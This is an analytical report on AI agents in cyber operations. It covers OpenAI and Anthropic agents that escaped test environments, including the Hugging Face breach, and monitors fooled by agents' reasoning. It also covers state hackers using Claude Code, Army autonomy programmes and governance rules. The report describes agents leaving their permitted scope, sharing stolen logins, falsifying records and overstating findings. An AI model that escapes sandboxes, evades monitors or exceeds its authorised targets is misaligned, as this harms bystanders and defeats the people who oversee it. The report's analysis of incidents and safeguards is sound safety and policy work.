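OpenAI attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but at least the impossible tasks were not rare. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible. The agent that tried to get past the package server on 8 May also had a task it could not complete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such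 warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

### Whether chance was to blame

Chance probably determined which agent first found a way out, but it does not explain why so many were looking for one. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join the board. Someone who knew the tasks and time limits could have predicted roughly which agents would cause trouble, though not which commands they would run.

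The number of agents made individual variation matter less. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

Once the agents can share what they find, one agent's success is enough for all of them. Turning off random sampling would not have solved this, because the agents had different tasks and would have tried different things anyway. No reruns of the later break-in at OpenAI are available, but the keys that earlier agents left behind are enough to explain it without assuming bad luck.

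Chance clearly did affect the outcome in one case. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its internal research model had stopped on its own. But when the company restarted that run from earlier points, the model continued the attack more often than not, so the original run seems to have been one of the luckier ones. Without random sampling, the model would have followed a single path from each point, and the reruns suggest that this path would more likely have led to further harm.

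There is less reason to blame chance for the other Claude incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about four out of five attempts at the simulated exercise. For the early version of Opus 4.6, nobody has published the reruns that would show whether chance was to blame. Chance is a bigger problem for testers of the newer models, because a short test could easily miss misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves 30 per cent of the time will get through three runs without incident about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

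### Where a fixed rule would have helped

A deterministic wrapper that blocked every connection out of the exercise would have stopped all seven of Anthropic's runs, regardless of the model's reasoning. Everyone involved thought such a barrier was in place. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the mistake. This check is easy, since an engineer only has to try to connect from inside the exercise and see whether the attempt fails.

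The prompt gave the models a false description of their environment and set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its reruns offer some support, since Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But the OpenAI agents were clearly told which one flaw they could use, and hundreds of them tried to get around that instruction.

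In OpenAI's case, the wrapper was the weak part. The package server fell well short of Anderson's reference monitor because it was a large commercial product with many functions the agents did not need, and they were able to tamper with it. It was also a confused deputy, since the agents could get it to use its internet access on their behalf, which Dubach describes as an allowed dependency becoming a path to the internet.

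Narrower permissions would have removed much of the danger. OpenAI could have given each agent its own fixed, read-only collection of packages, with no live server behind it. The agents would then have lacked this route to the internet and a shared place to leave messages, but they could not have installed packages missing from the collection. After the breach, OpenAI removed the server from this environment. It is also adding two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one outside it. The outer layer matters because some agents had taken over the machine that hosted their sandbox and could have compromised any control on it.

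The breach is a real example of the gap in the penetration-test wrapper, whose list of permitted addresses could not stop an agent from using a permitted machine to reach others. OpenAI's agents were allowed to contact one internal server and used it to reach other systems.

### Alarms and the people who answer them

Both companies have since tested whether newer monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI prefers to have a model read each agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, because those agents often described exactly what they were doing.

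When Anthropic tried a monitor of the same general type on its own cases, it missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody could be hurt. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and its current cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three. Reading an agent's reasoning therefore helps when the agent admits breaking the rules, but can mislead when the reasoning contains a convincing excuse. All these tests benefited from hindsight, since the developers already knew what they were looking for.

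On 27 June, the monitoring worked and people correctly traced the activity to its source, but they let it continue, so a better alarm would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This should prevent a repeat of the 27 June decision, but it will also stop some harmless runs, and pausing would be riskier in an adversary's network.

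### How far the findings carry

Companies wrote most of this evidence about themselves. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's review covered, agreed on the questions, and could remove anything not already public. The review left out the earlier training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the quality of the company's safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out that the review covered a narrow period. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It says that it stands by its conclusions, but that some of its drafting was influenced by worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

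The three reviewers had six days, far too little time to read the transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found it unreliable and its readings sometimes too favourable to the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This problem is less likely to have affected the main counts than the judgements about motive, because METR could check samples of messages against the runs that produced them.

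The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine the causes in training too, which could take weeks or months. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for investigators to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have, required by law if necessary. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR that will last at least eight weeks and cover a wider range of transcripts. Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational, then as serious misalignment after studying the same runs more closely, which is a good argument for outside review.

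The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI found that its research models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products, though it calls some of these experiments preliminary. The result is encouraging for the public but less so for a military command, even one that keeps careful instructions and has a second model review actions, because a few agents can still do serious harm. As a rough calculation, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave seven, and one agent was enough to find the logins and post them for the rest.

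## Reports on cyber attacks carried out with AI agents

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated break-ins that nobody had asked for. In other cases, people have used agents to break into computers on purpose. Security companies and AI developers describe these attacks in threat reports, which show how well agents perform when told to attack.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators got past Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

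People chose the targets and entered them into a program the group had written. The program split the work into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, collected and tested logins, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes detailed enough for another operator to take over.

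Once an operation was under way, people mainly decided whether Claude could break in, whether it could use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. In one example, the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving an attack that Claude had prepared and carried out over one to four hours. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. These operators spent far longer on each decision than the volunteers in the approval experiments, who took about half a minute at most. Anthropic does not report how often the operators refused.

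Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pattern and speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second. That speed and pattern are good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but the percentage depends on what counts as work. If the shorter reviews in the two examples went with the shorter runs, people accounted for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the time. Their share would be much larger if it included building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the AI, but he did not call it fully automatic.

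### What the errors cost the attackers

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. According to Anthropic, the operators had to check every claimed result, which remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A program can detect a false login immediately by trying it, but each failed attempt may alert the target, and the risk grows with each one. Judging whether a document is really secret takes a person who knows the subject, and that person's time limits how many targets the group can handle. Klein said that after listing a target's systems, Claude did not test them until a person had reviewed the list. Running more copies of Claude would have sped up the searching but not this review.

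Anthropic gives no error rate beyond "frequently" and "occasionally". It also doesn't discuss weaknesses that Claude overlooked, which the operators would probably never have known about. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in *When AI Agents Attack* (July 2026) that the most advanced systems still struggled with long-term planning and recovering from errors, but GPT-6 Astra's later results on AISI's hardest range suggest that this is changing quickly.

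### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Threat reports normally include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing tools could already do what it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those defenders, but the public still cannot check the report's claims.

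Indicators could show that the attacks happened but would reveal little about how autonomous they were. To judge autonomy, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cyber-defence agency CISA, wanted to see prompts, failures and the number of times people had to intervene. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90 per cent figure and thought conventional scripts could have been about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial, but said critics were overlooking how much the AI had directed the sequence. The doubters have shown that Anthropic did not prove its figure, but not that the figure is wrong.

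Klein's public evidence for blaming China included similarities to earlier Chinese operations and a list of targets that would interest the Ministry of State Security. The group also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, but Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model and suggested that they wanted the publicity. The hackers may simply have thought Claude was the best tool available.

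### Taiwan

In July 2026 attackers used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems for about four days. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the findings of Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered 1,395 files from the operation. By Dream's account, up to eight agents worked at once, and they compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents changed tactics when blocked, and separate agents rechecked findings before the system treated them as confirmed. If the rechecking worked, the attackers had automated some of the checking that GTG-1002's operators did by hand, although agents built on similar models may make the same errors.

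Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, and the Taiwanese government then confirmed that it had been attacked in July. The head of Taiwan's network information centre, quoted in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), said it was believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs instead described a hybrid of manual work and agents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. The accounts may differ because Dream worked from the agents' own files, which might show little of what people did elsewhere, while the ministry had monitored the networks under attack. Even on Dream's account, somebody must have chosen the target and set the goal, as the security researcher Cris Thomas pointed out.

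The ministry said the attack came from overseas but named no country. Dream's researchers found internal messages in simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China but not in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that this pointed to operators with a likely connection to China. The use of simplified Chinese does not show that a government employed the operators, and Dream blamed no particular group.

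Sources also differ on how far the agents got. Lagonsin writes that they moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy-sector companies, but The Straits Times says only that they scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. If Dream's counts of accounts and records are based on what the agents wrote down, they need confirmation from the victims, because Claude's reports to GTG-1002 were often wrong.

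### Mexico

Gambit Security, another Israeli company, says that an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) attributes the breaches to a single operator with financial motives. It describes the evidence as stronger than for GTG-1002, because investigators recovered a forensic record of the operation, while only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the earlier campaign.

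Gambit did not think a foreign government was involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. But several of the supposed victims denied a breach. The tax authority found no sign of one in its access logs, and the electoral institute had not identified one. Monterrey's water utility reported no intrusion, but its statement covered only the second half of 2025, when the campaign had barely begun. Agencies have reasons to deny a breach and can also miss one. Given Anthropic's response, their denials cast more doubt on Gambit's list of victims than on the attack itself. Gambit also counted 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes companies, people who have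 died or duplicates.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attackers entered more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. That is about five commands per prompt, so a person was directing the agent fairly closely. Throughout the campaign, Claude also refused some requests and asked for evidence of authorisation, the kind of unreliability Pentagon officials had feared.

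Gambit attributes about 75 per cent of the remote activity to Claude, counting only commands run on the victims' computers. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent for GTG-1002 covers tactical work in general, so the two cannot be compared directly. Neither percentage shows who was in control, because a model can run most of the commands while a person makes every important decision.

### Errors a criminal can ignore

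These attackers succeeded with agents that were sometimes wrong or uncooperative. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* cites GTG-1002 to argue that attackers can tolerate errors, because invented logins did the attackers little harm but would mislead a defender's investigation.

An agent's unreliability matters less to a criminal with many possible victims than to a military command with one authorised target. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any one organisation and a 5 per cent chance of entering a bystander's system on the way. A criminal who tries 30 organisations has a 96 per cent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The agent also has a 79 per cent chance of entering at least one bystander's system (1 − 0.95³⁰), but the criminal can ignore that. The military command has only the 10 per cent chance. It cannot switch to another target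 if the agent fails, and it has to answer for any bystander's system the agent enters. It could try the same target again, but by then the defenders may be watching.

Errors can also hurt the attackers, however. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the security company Volexity lists "nonsensical decisions" among the signs that a suspected Chinese group was using language models. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 through its sustained activity, and Dream obtained a detailed record of the attackers' operation in Taiwan. A clumsy command that exposes an attack does far less harm to a criminal, who can open another account and move on to an easier victim, than to an intelligence service that has spent months getting into one ministry.

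How much error an attacker will tolerate depends on how much it has invested in a target, as well as on the law. If Anthropic's attribution is right, GTG-1002 was a state group that tolerated a good deal of error, since it targeted about 30 organisations and is known to have broken into only a few.

The blog essay also points out that defenders can handle errors more easily because they control the sensors and rules on their own networks. This control lets them check a model's claims against the facts and often undo a wrong action. A lawful operator on an adversary's network needs to be just as careful but has much less control.

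### Useful is not the same as suitable

The reports support Pugh's argument that hostile actors will use agents whatever rules the United States adopts. They also suggest that agents let small groups attempt more. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. One person breaking into nine agencies would fit that claim.

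But a state bound by law also needs to know what else the agents accessed. According to Lagonsin, the agents in the Taiwanese case moved from government accounts to technology suppliers and energy companies, and looked for another route whenever one was blocked. This persistence would be useful for espionage, but if a command were authorised to enter only one ministry, every supplier its agents entered would be a separate violation. The available reports do not include the agents' instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents followed them.

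In the GTG-1002 campaign, people gave approval at roughly the points where a lawful operator would want it. But as far as Anthropic's report shows, they were checking whether a finding was real and worth pursuing. A lawful reviewer would also have to check who owns the target and whether the operation is authorised, and the campaign provides no evidence of how well people judge either.

### The attacks that go unreported

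Threat reports can't show how often attacks with AI agents fail, because they leave out most failures. If an agent never gets in, its target may have nothing to report, and its operator has no reason to publish the attempt. An AI company can find failed attempts in its own logs, but only those made with its own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. None of the hacking cases involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so the published attacks may understate what agents can now do. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the report includes indicators of compromise, unlike the report on GTG-1002, but no overall figures for misuse. In a separate analysis,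 Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into standard categories. These describe what attackers did, which is useful to defenders, but not how often the model made mistakes.

Commercial interests add to the uncertainty, because companies that sell AI or security products can benefit when attacks look serious. Dream works with governments that fear such attacks, and Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 ends by recommending AI for defence. Victims have an incentive to play down the damage. Anthropic, Dream and Gambit have records of these operations that could settle some of the disputes. Independent reviewers with access to those records could count the false findings, the human corrections and any computers the agents entered that their instructions didn't cover.

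## What governments build, permit and require

Army Cyber Command defends the US Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries. It has two programmes that give AI agents very different amounts of freedom. Task Force Lexington trains agents for specific jobs and gradually relaxes their limits, while ECHOTRIBBLE seeks an offensive agent that needs hardly any supervision.

### Task Force Lexington

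Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, announced the task force at a conference in August 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), it began in April and has eight to ten military and civilian members. They build agents for jobs that people in the command already do, including those of the host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion, and the exploitation analyst, who looks for ways into a target's systems. The task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that followed human working methods. By August, some agents were playing the attacker in exercises, and 17 groups of agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day.

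The command treats each agent like a new recruit. Eubank explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent has a qualification record for its job and goes on missions with a person watching. If it makes a mistake, it learns the correct method and retrains. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* adds that the agents first worked in a sandbox and moved onto the Army's part of the Pentagon's network over time. Ceder's Military Times report on a speech Eubank gave in October describes a governance board that decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop for now.

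Starting on the Army's own network makes sense because staff there can see an agent's mistakes and often repair them. But "human in the loop" can mean several things. Eubank said that every team of agents checks in daily with a human team that reviews its work. If that is the main form of supervision, people find mistakes after the agent has made them, whereas an approval gate would stop the agent before it acted. Daily review could also be a lot of work. Eubank said an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, and at that pace each daily check would cover about three months of an officer's output.

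Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", which he credited to the command's tight framework. The failure rate is hard to judge from this without the number of missions. Suppose each of the 17 groups had completed one independent mission a day for 60 days. By the rule of three, 1,020 missions without a failure would still be compatible with an agent straying as often as once in every 340 missions. That figure would apply only to the Army's own network and to the supervision in force at the time. Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and each reduction puts the agents in conditions that the earlier missions did not test. Strictly speaking, the count of missions without a failure also has to start again whenever an agent is retrained.

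The command says it trains agents to the same standard as people, but meeting that standard is less reassuring for an agent than for a person. A qualification test for people can leave out common sense, but an agent's test would have to include it because Marcellino found it missing in models.

The task force avoids the most advanced commercial models, partly because of their cost and partly because Eubank sees a lack of AI governance. The failure rates AISI measured for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models therefore do not directly apply to the Army's agents. A weaker model might do less damage if it acted outside its orders, but it might also misinterpret them more often.

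### From detecting to acting

Under Project Griffin, the Army plans to let AI agents detect intruders on its networks and act against them within limits set by a human operator. MeriTalk reported that the Army expected to award the first two contracts on 16 October. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the aim was to respond to thousands of autonomous attacks without an operator having to handle each one manually.

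He also said that the Army's existing monitoring system detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. To judge whether an agent should act on the system's alarms, the Army would also need to know the rate of false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 out of a million events on a network are malicious, and the system detects 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An agent that disconnected a computer after every alarm would mostly disconnect innocent users, which is why detection and response need separate tests.

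Eubank's staff are working on what he calls a "risk acceptance continuum". Breaking Defense takes this to mean that some threats may be so serious and move so fast that agents have to make decisions now reserved for people. For now, Eubank says, "humans are all responsible for risk". A continuum is more useful than a single rule, because disconnecting one laptop carries a very different risk from shutting down a base's network. But commanders can place a decision on the continuum only if they know roughly how often the agent gets it wrong.

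### ECHOTRIBBLE

The second programme is officially called the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command and its technology centre set the requirements and rules of engagement. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, deals with the companies that want to build the tool.

The tool's most controversial requirement is that it "must operate with minimal human oversight", which Stanciuc (2026) found on the non-profit's public website and reported in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. An event summary on the same site describes a tool that moves through networks on its own to identify and neutralise threats or targets. On 19 October, Biddle (2026) revealed leaked documents in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. One of them, a question-and-answer document for contractors, makes clear that offensive missions are the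 main focus. In that document, neutralising a target can mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting it.

The programme is at an early stage, and the Army has not announced a working tool. Companies submitted 65 proposals. Five companies presented their ideas in early October, and on 8 October the organisers chose one, which they have not named. According to its June slides, the Army planned to have a prototype around 23 November, about six months after work started. But there was still no contract on 20 October, and six months from then would be late April 2027.

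Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) also reports that the agents should contact the Army as little as possible and delete themselves when they finish. Both features help keep an operation secret, but they would make the agents harder to control. An officer who hears almost nothing from an agent cannot supervise it live, and investigators may have no log to show what went wrong.

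The main targeting limit in the documents is a set of "predefined triggers" that operators use to tell the agents what to attack and where. A trigger could work well for the last stage of an operation. If ordinary code must confirm that the agent has reached a listed machine before the agent can delete anything, a mistake in the model's reasoning cannot start the deletion elsewhere. But if the model itself decides whether the conditions are met, the trigger is only a written instruction. The reports don't make clear which design the Army has in mind.

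Even a trigger enforced by code would come too late to keep the agent out of the dentist's computer, as would an approval gate at the last step. The trigger would also be weaker than a wrapper on the operator's own equipment, because an agent working far from its operator has to carry its rules with it, and they then run on machines where the adversary may be able to tamper with them.

### Objections and the Army's answer

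Anderson of the AI security firm and Marcellino of RAND, whose objections appeared in the first section, worried about the agent's route and its judgement. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, objected more broadly. He told Biddle that it is "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, because AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets and, in simulations, have been willing to kill to achieve their goals. METR's transcripts from the Hugging Face breach are good evidence for the claim about unintended targets. The simulations are weaker evidence, since a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his opposition is no surprise, but the incidents he refers to are on record.

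The Army has not explained how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage, and Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about it. Its officials have defended using agents in general. Eubank's argument to DefenseScoop, much like Pugh's, was that good and bad people everywhere are learning AI, so the Army should stay ahead of them. That does not explain why an attacking agent needs so little oversight, and the need for speed is less persuasive as a reason here than for Project Griffin.

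A better reason for minimal oversight is that the tool is required to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent inside such a system may have no way to ask for permission, so the choice is between an agent that acts alone and no agent at all. That justifies minimal oversight only for air-gapped targets, and it makes the limits that the command sets beforehand much more important. For a target that the agent can reach over a live connection, the command could still require approval before the agent enters each new machine.

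A request to contractors is good evidence of what the buyer wants, but not of what the contractor will deliver or how commanders will use it. The ECHOTRIBBLE tool may never be used in a real operation. Eubank's statement that all current work has a human in the loop could be true even though his command is ordering a tool designed to need almost no human involvement.

### The weapons directive and cyber operations

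The Pentagon's best-known rules on autonomy would not apply to such a tool. Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose definitions figured in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Both the 2012 original and the January 2023 edition expressly exclude autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities.

With some exceptions, the directive requires approval from senior officials for physical weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, once before formal development and again before use in the field. Developers have to test these weapons under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who takes countermeasures. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from its operator before continuing. When the software changes,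 testers have to check that the weapon's safety features still work.

The requirement to stop or ask would be particularly useful for cyber agents, because in AISI's July evaluation and the Hugging Face breach, agents that could not reach their goal by permitted means looked for other means. A geographical limit would be harder to apply, because an agent can cross several countries' networks in minutes and an internet address does not reliably show where a computer is. The closest equivalent would be a list of permitted machines.

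The law of armed conflict also limits cyber operations. It forbids attacks on civilian objects, and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. US law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of using a cyber capability as a weapon, with an exception for covert action. But lawmakers notified afterwards cannot prevent a mistake in the operation, and neither rule specifies how much an AI agent may do without human involvement.

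Classified orders may be stricter than the public rules and could, for instance, require a named officer to approve every target. Outsiders can learn from the public rules which duties the armed forces have openly accepted, but not whether classified orders fill the gaps or whether units follow either.

### Private companies and the August memorandum

In August 2026 the president allowed private companies to carry out offensive cyber operations. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, his national security memorandum sets up a programme for authorised companies to carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight.

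The programme defines a target as any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. A gang that takes only some of its orders from an intelligence service would still qualify. The programme treats a group as a legitimate target unless the intelligence agencies provide clear evidence of a government connection.

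This presumption makes attribution errors more dangerous. After the attack on Taiwan, investigators had more than a thousand of the attackers' files but still could not say publicly which group was responsible. If a company's agent enters a server that looks criminal but belongs to a state, that state may see the intrusion as an American attack.

The memorandum also prohibits operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or likely to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Someone therefore has to predict the effects of each operation. An operation with a 1 per cent chance of killing someone is not "likely" to do so in the ordinary sense, but 100 independent operations of this kind have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one death (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Officials could read "likely" more strictly, or set a limit for the programme as a whole. For an operation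 run by an agent, they would also need the kind of bound that is missing according to the restated argument.

The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. Just Security infers that the administration is probably open to using them, citing the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in the AI industry and reports in June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos for offensive operations. The inference is reasonable, but the memorandum does not authorise any particular agent, and the officials who write the detailed rules can still restrict their use.

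### Guardrails proposed for state use

An article in Just Security from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposes eight guardrails for these operations. It builds on an earlier report by the institute on agents that can conduct cyber operations at the level of sophisticated criminal groups. That report identified three ways operators could lose control of such agents: the agents may be misaligned, an adversary may exploit them, or several agents may fail together. According to the article, losing control during a state operation could lead to military escalation or interference with other American operations.

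Three of the guardrails apply before an operation. The government would test each system in secure, realistic cyber ranges. Senior officials would then certify that the system is fit for the work, and political leaders would certify that its use is appropriate. Several congressional committees would learn of every decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it. The government would also limit AI operations to targets where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

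Certification would give cyber agents something like the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for physical weapons, and it would make particular people answerable for the decision. Its value depends on the tests behind it, so a certificate should at least list the agent version, instructions and type of target that the tests covered.

The article calls for real-time monitoring during an operation, a built-in way to constrain the agent or shut it down, and training for the people who would use it. OpenAI's response to its June alarm showed that the training matters as much as the equipment. An agent that communicates as little as ECHOTRIBBLE's could hardly meet the requirement for monitoring and intervention.

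The remaining three guardrails concern what happens when something goes wrong. Companies would keep detailed logs that nobody can alter, face stronger penalties for negligence or breach of contract, and report every operation that exceeded its limits. The programme's coordinating office would pass these reports to Congress. Given the falsified records that METR found, the logs would have to be inaccessible to the agents. The penalties would give companies a reason to supervise their agents. The reports could eventually be used to calculate a failure rate if companies also reported how many operations went as planned.

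The list does not expressly require fixed rules outside the model, least privilege or human approval of individual actions, but its call for a way to constrain agents could include all three. A government that adopted the list would do well to make least privilege explicit, because task-bound permissions worked well in the comparison by Aljumaily and colleagues. However, the government could enforce such permissions only at points it controls.

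### Voluntary guidance

Governments have also written guidance for others who use or develop AI agents. In May 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued guidance that recommends least privilege, which means giving agents only the access they need. The guidance is voluntary, as are the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October for companies that train and test capable agents.

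The October practices are more specific about cases in which an agent exceeds its instructions, and define these cases as control incidents. The definition includes breaches of unwritten policies, so it would cover an agent that enters a stranger's computer because nobody had told it not to. According to the practices, the weaknesses that agents can be expected to find include misconfigurations like the one in Anthropic's exercises.

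The definition leaves out prompt injection. That is sensible for a company that wants to know whether its own model acts out of scope without outside influence, since the company can handle prompt injection as an ordinary attack. A military command needs to count both kinds of incident, because the distinction makes no difference to a bystander whose computer the agent enters. If the agent had two control incidents in 1,000 operations and adversaries misdirected it in another eight, a report that followed the definition would include only two of the ten out-of-scope actions.

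The NSA helped write the practices and runs offensive operations, but the practices do not govern what it does with a finished agent. An armed force could still adopt most of the advice, because least privilege and a clearly stated scope are just as useful to an attacker.

On 18 November 2026, US senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for strong security standards for autonomous agents and faster deployment of defensive AI tools (bdnews24, *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). They argued that the country cannot rely on individual companies to solve a problem that affects the whole digital economy. Their letter was about protecting American systems. Standards written for that purpose might improve the agents the government buys, but would not by themselves limit how it uses them abroad.

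### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. National and international law, rather than the Act, would therefore apply to a French or Dutch military command that used an AI agent against another state.

The Act does require companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties could make a model safer before an army buys it. The October practices might do the same in the United States, but only the European duties are compulsory. The European duties do not specify when the army must have a person approve an action.

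The purpose of an operation also matters more in Europe, because the exclusion does not extend to law enforcement. If a police force used an agent to take down a criminal group's servers, the Act could apply. But its list of high-risk police uses includes profiling and assessing the reliability of evidence, not hacking, so the police would probably escape the Act's strictest requirements, even though their agent could enter the wrong computer as easily as a military agent could.
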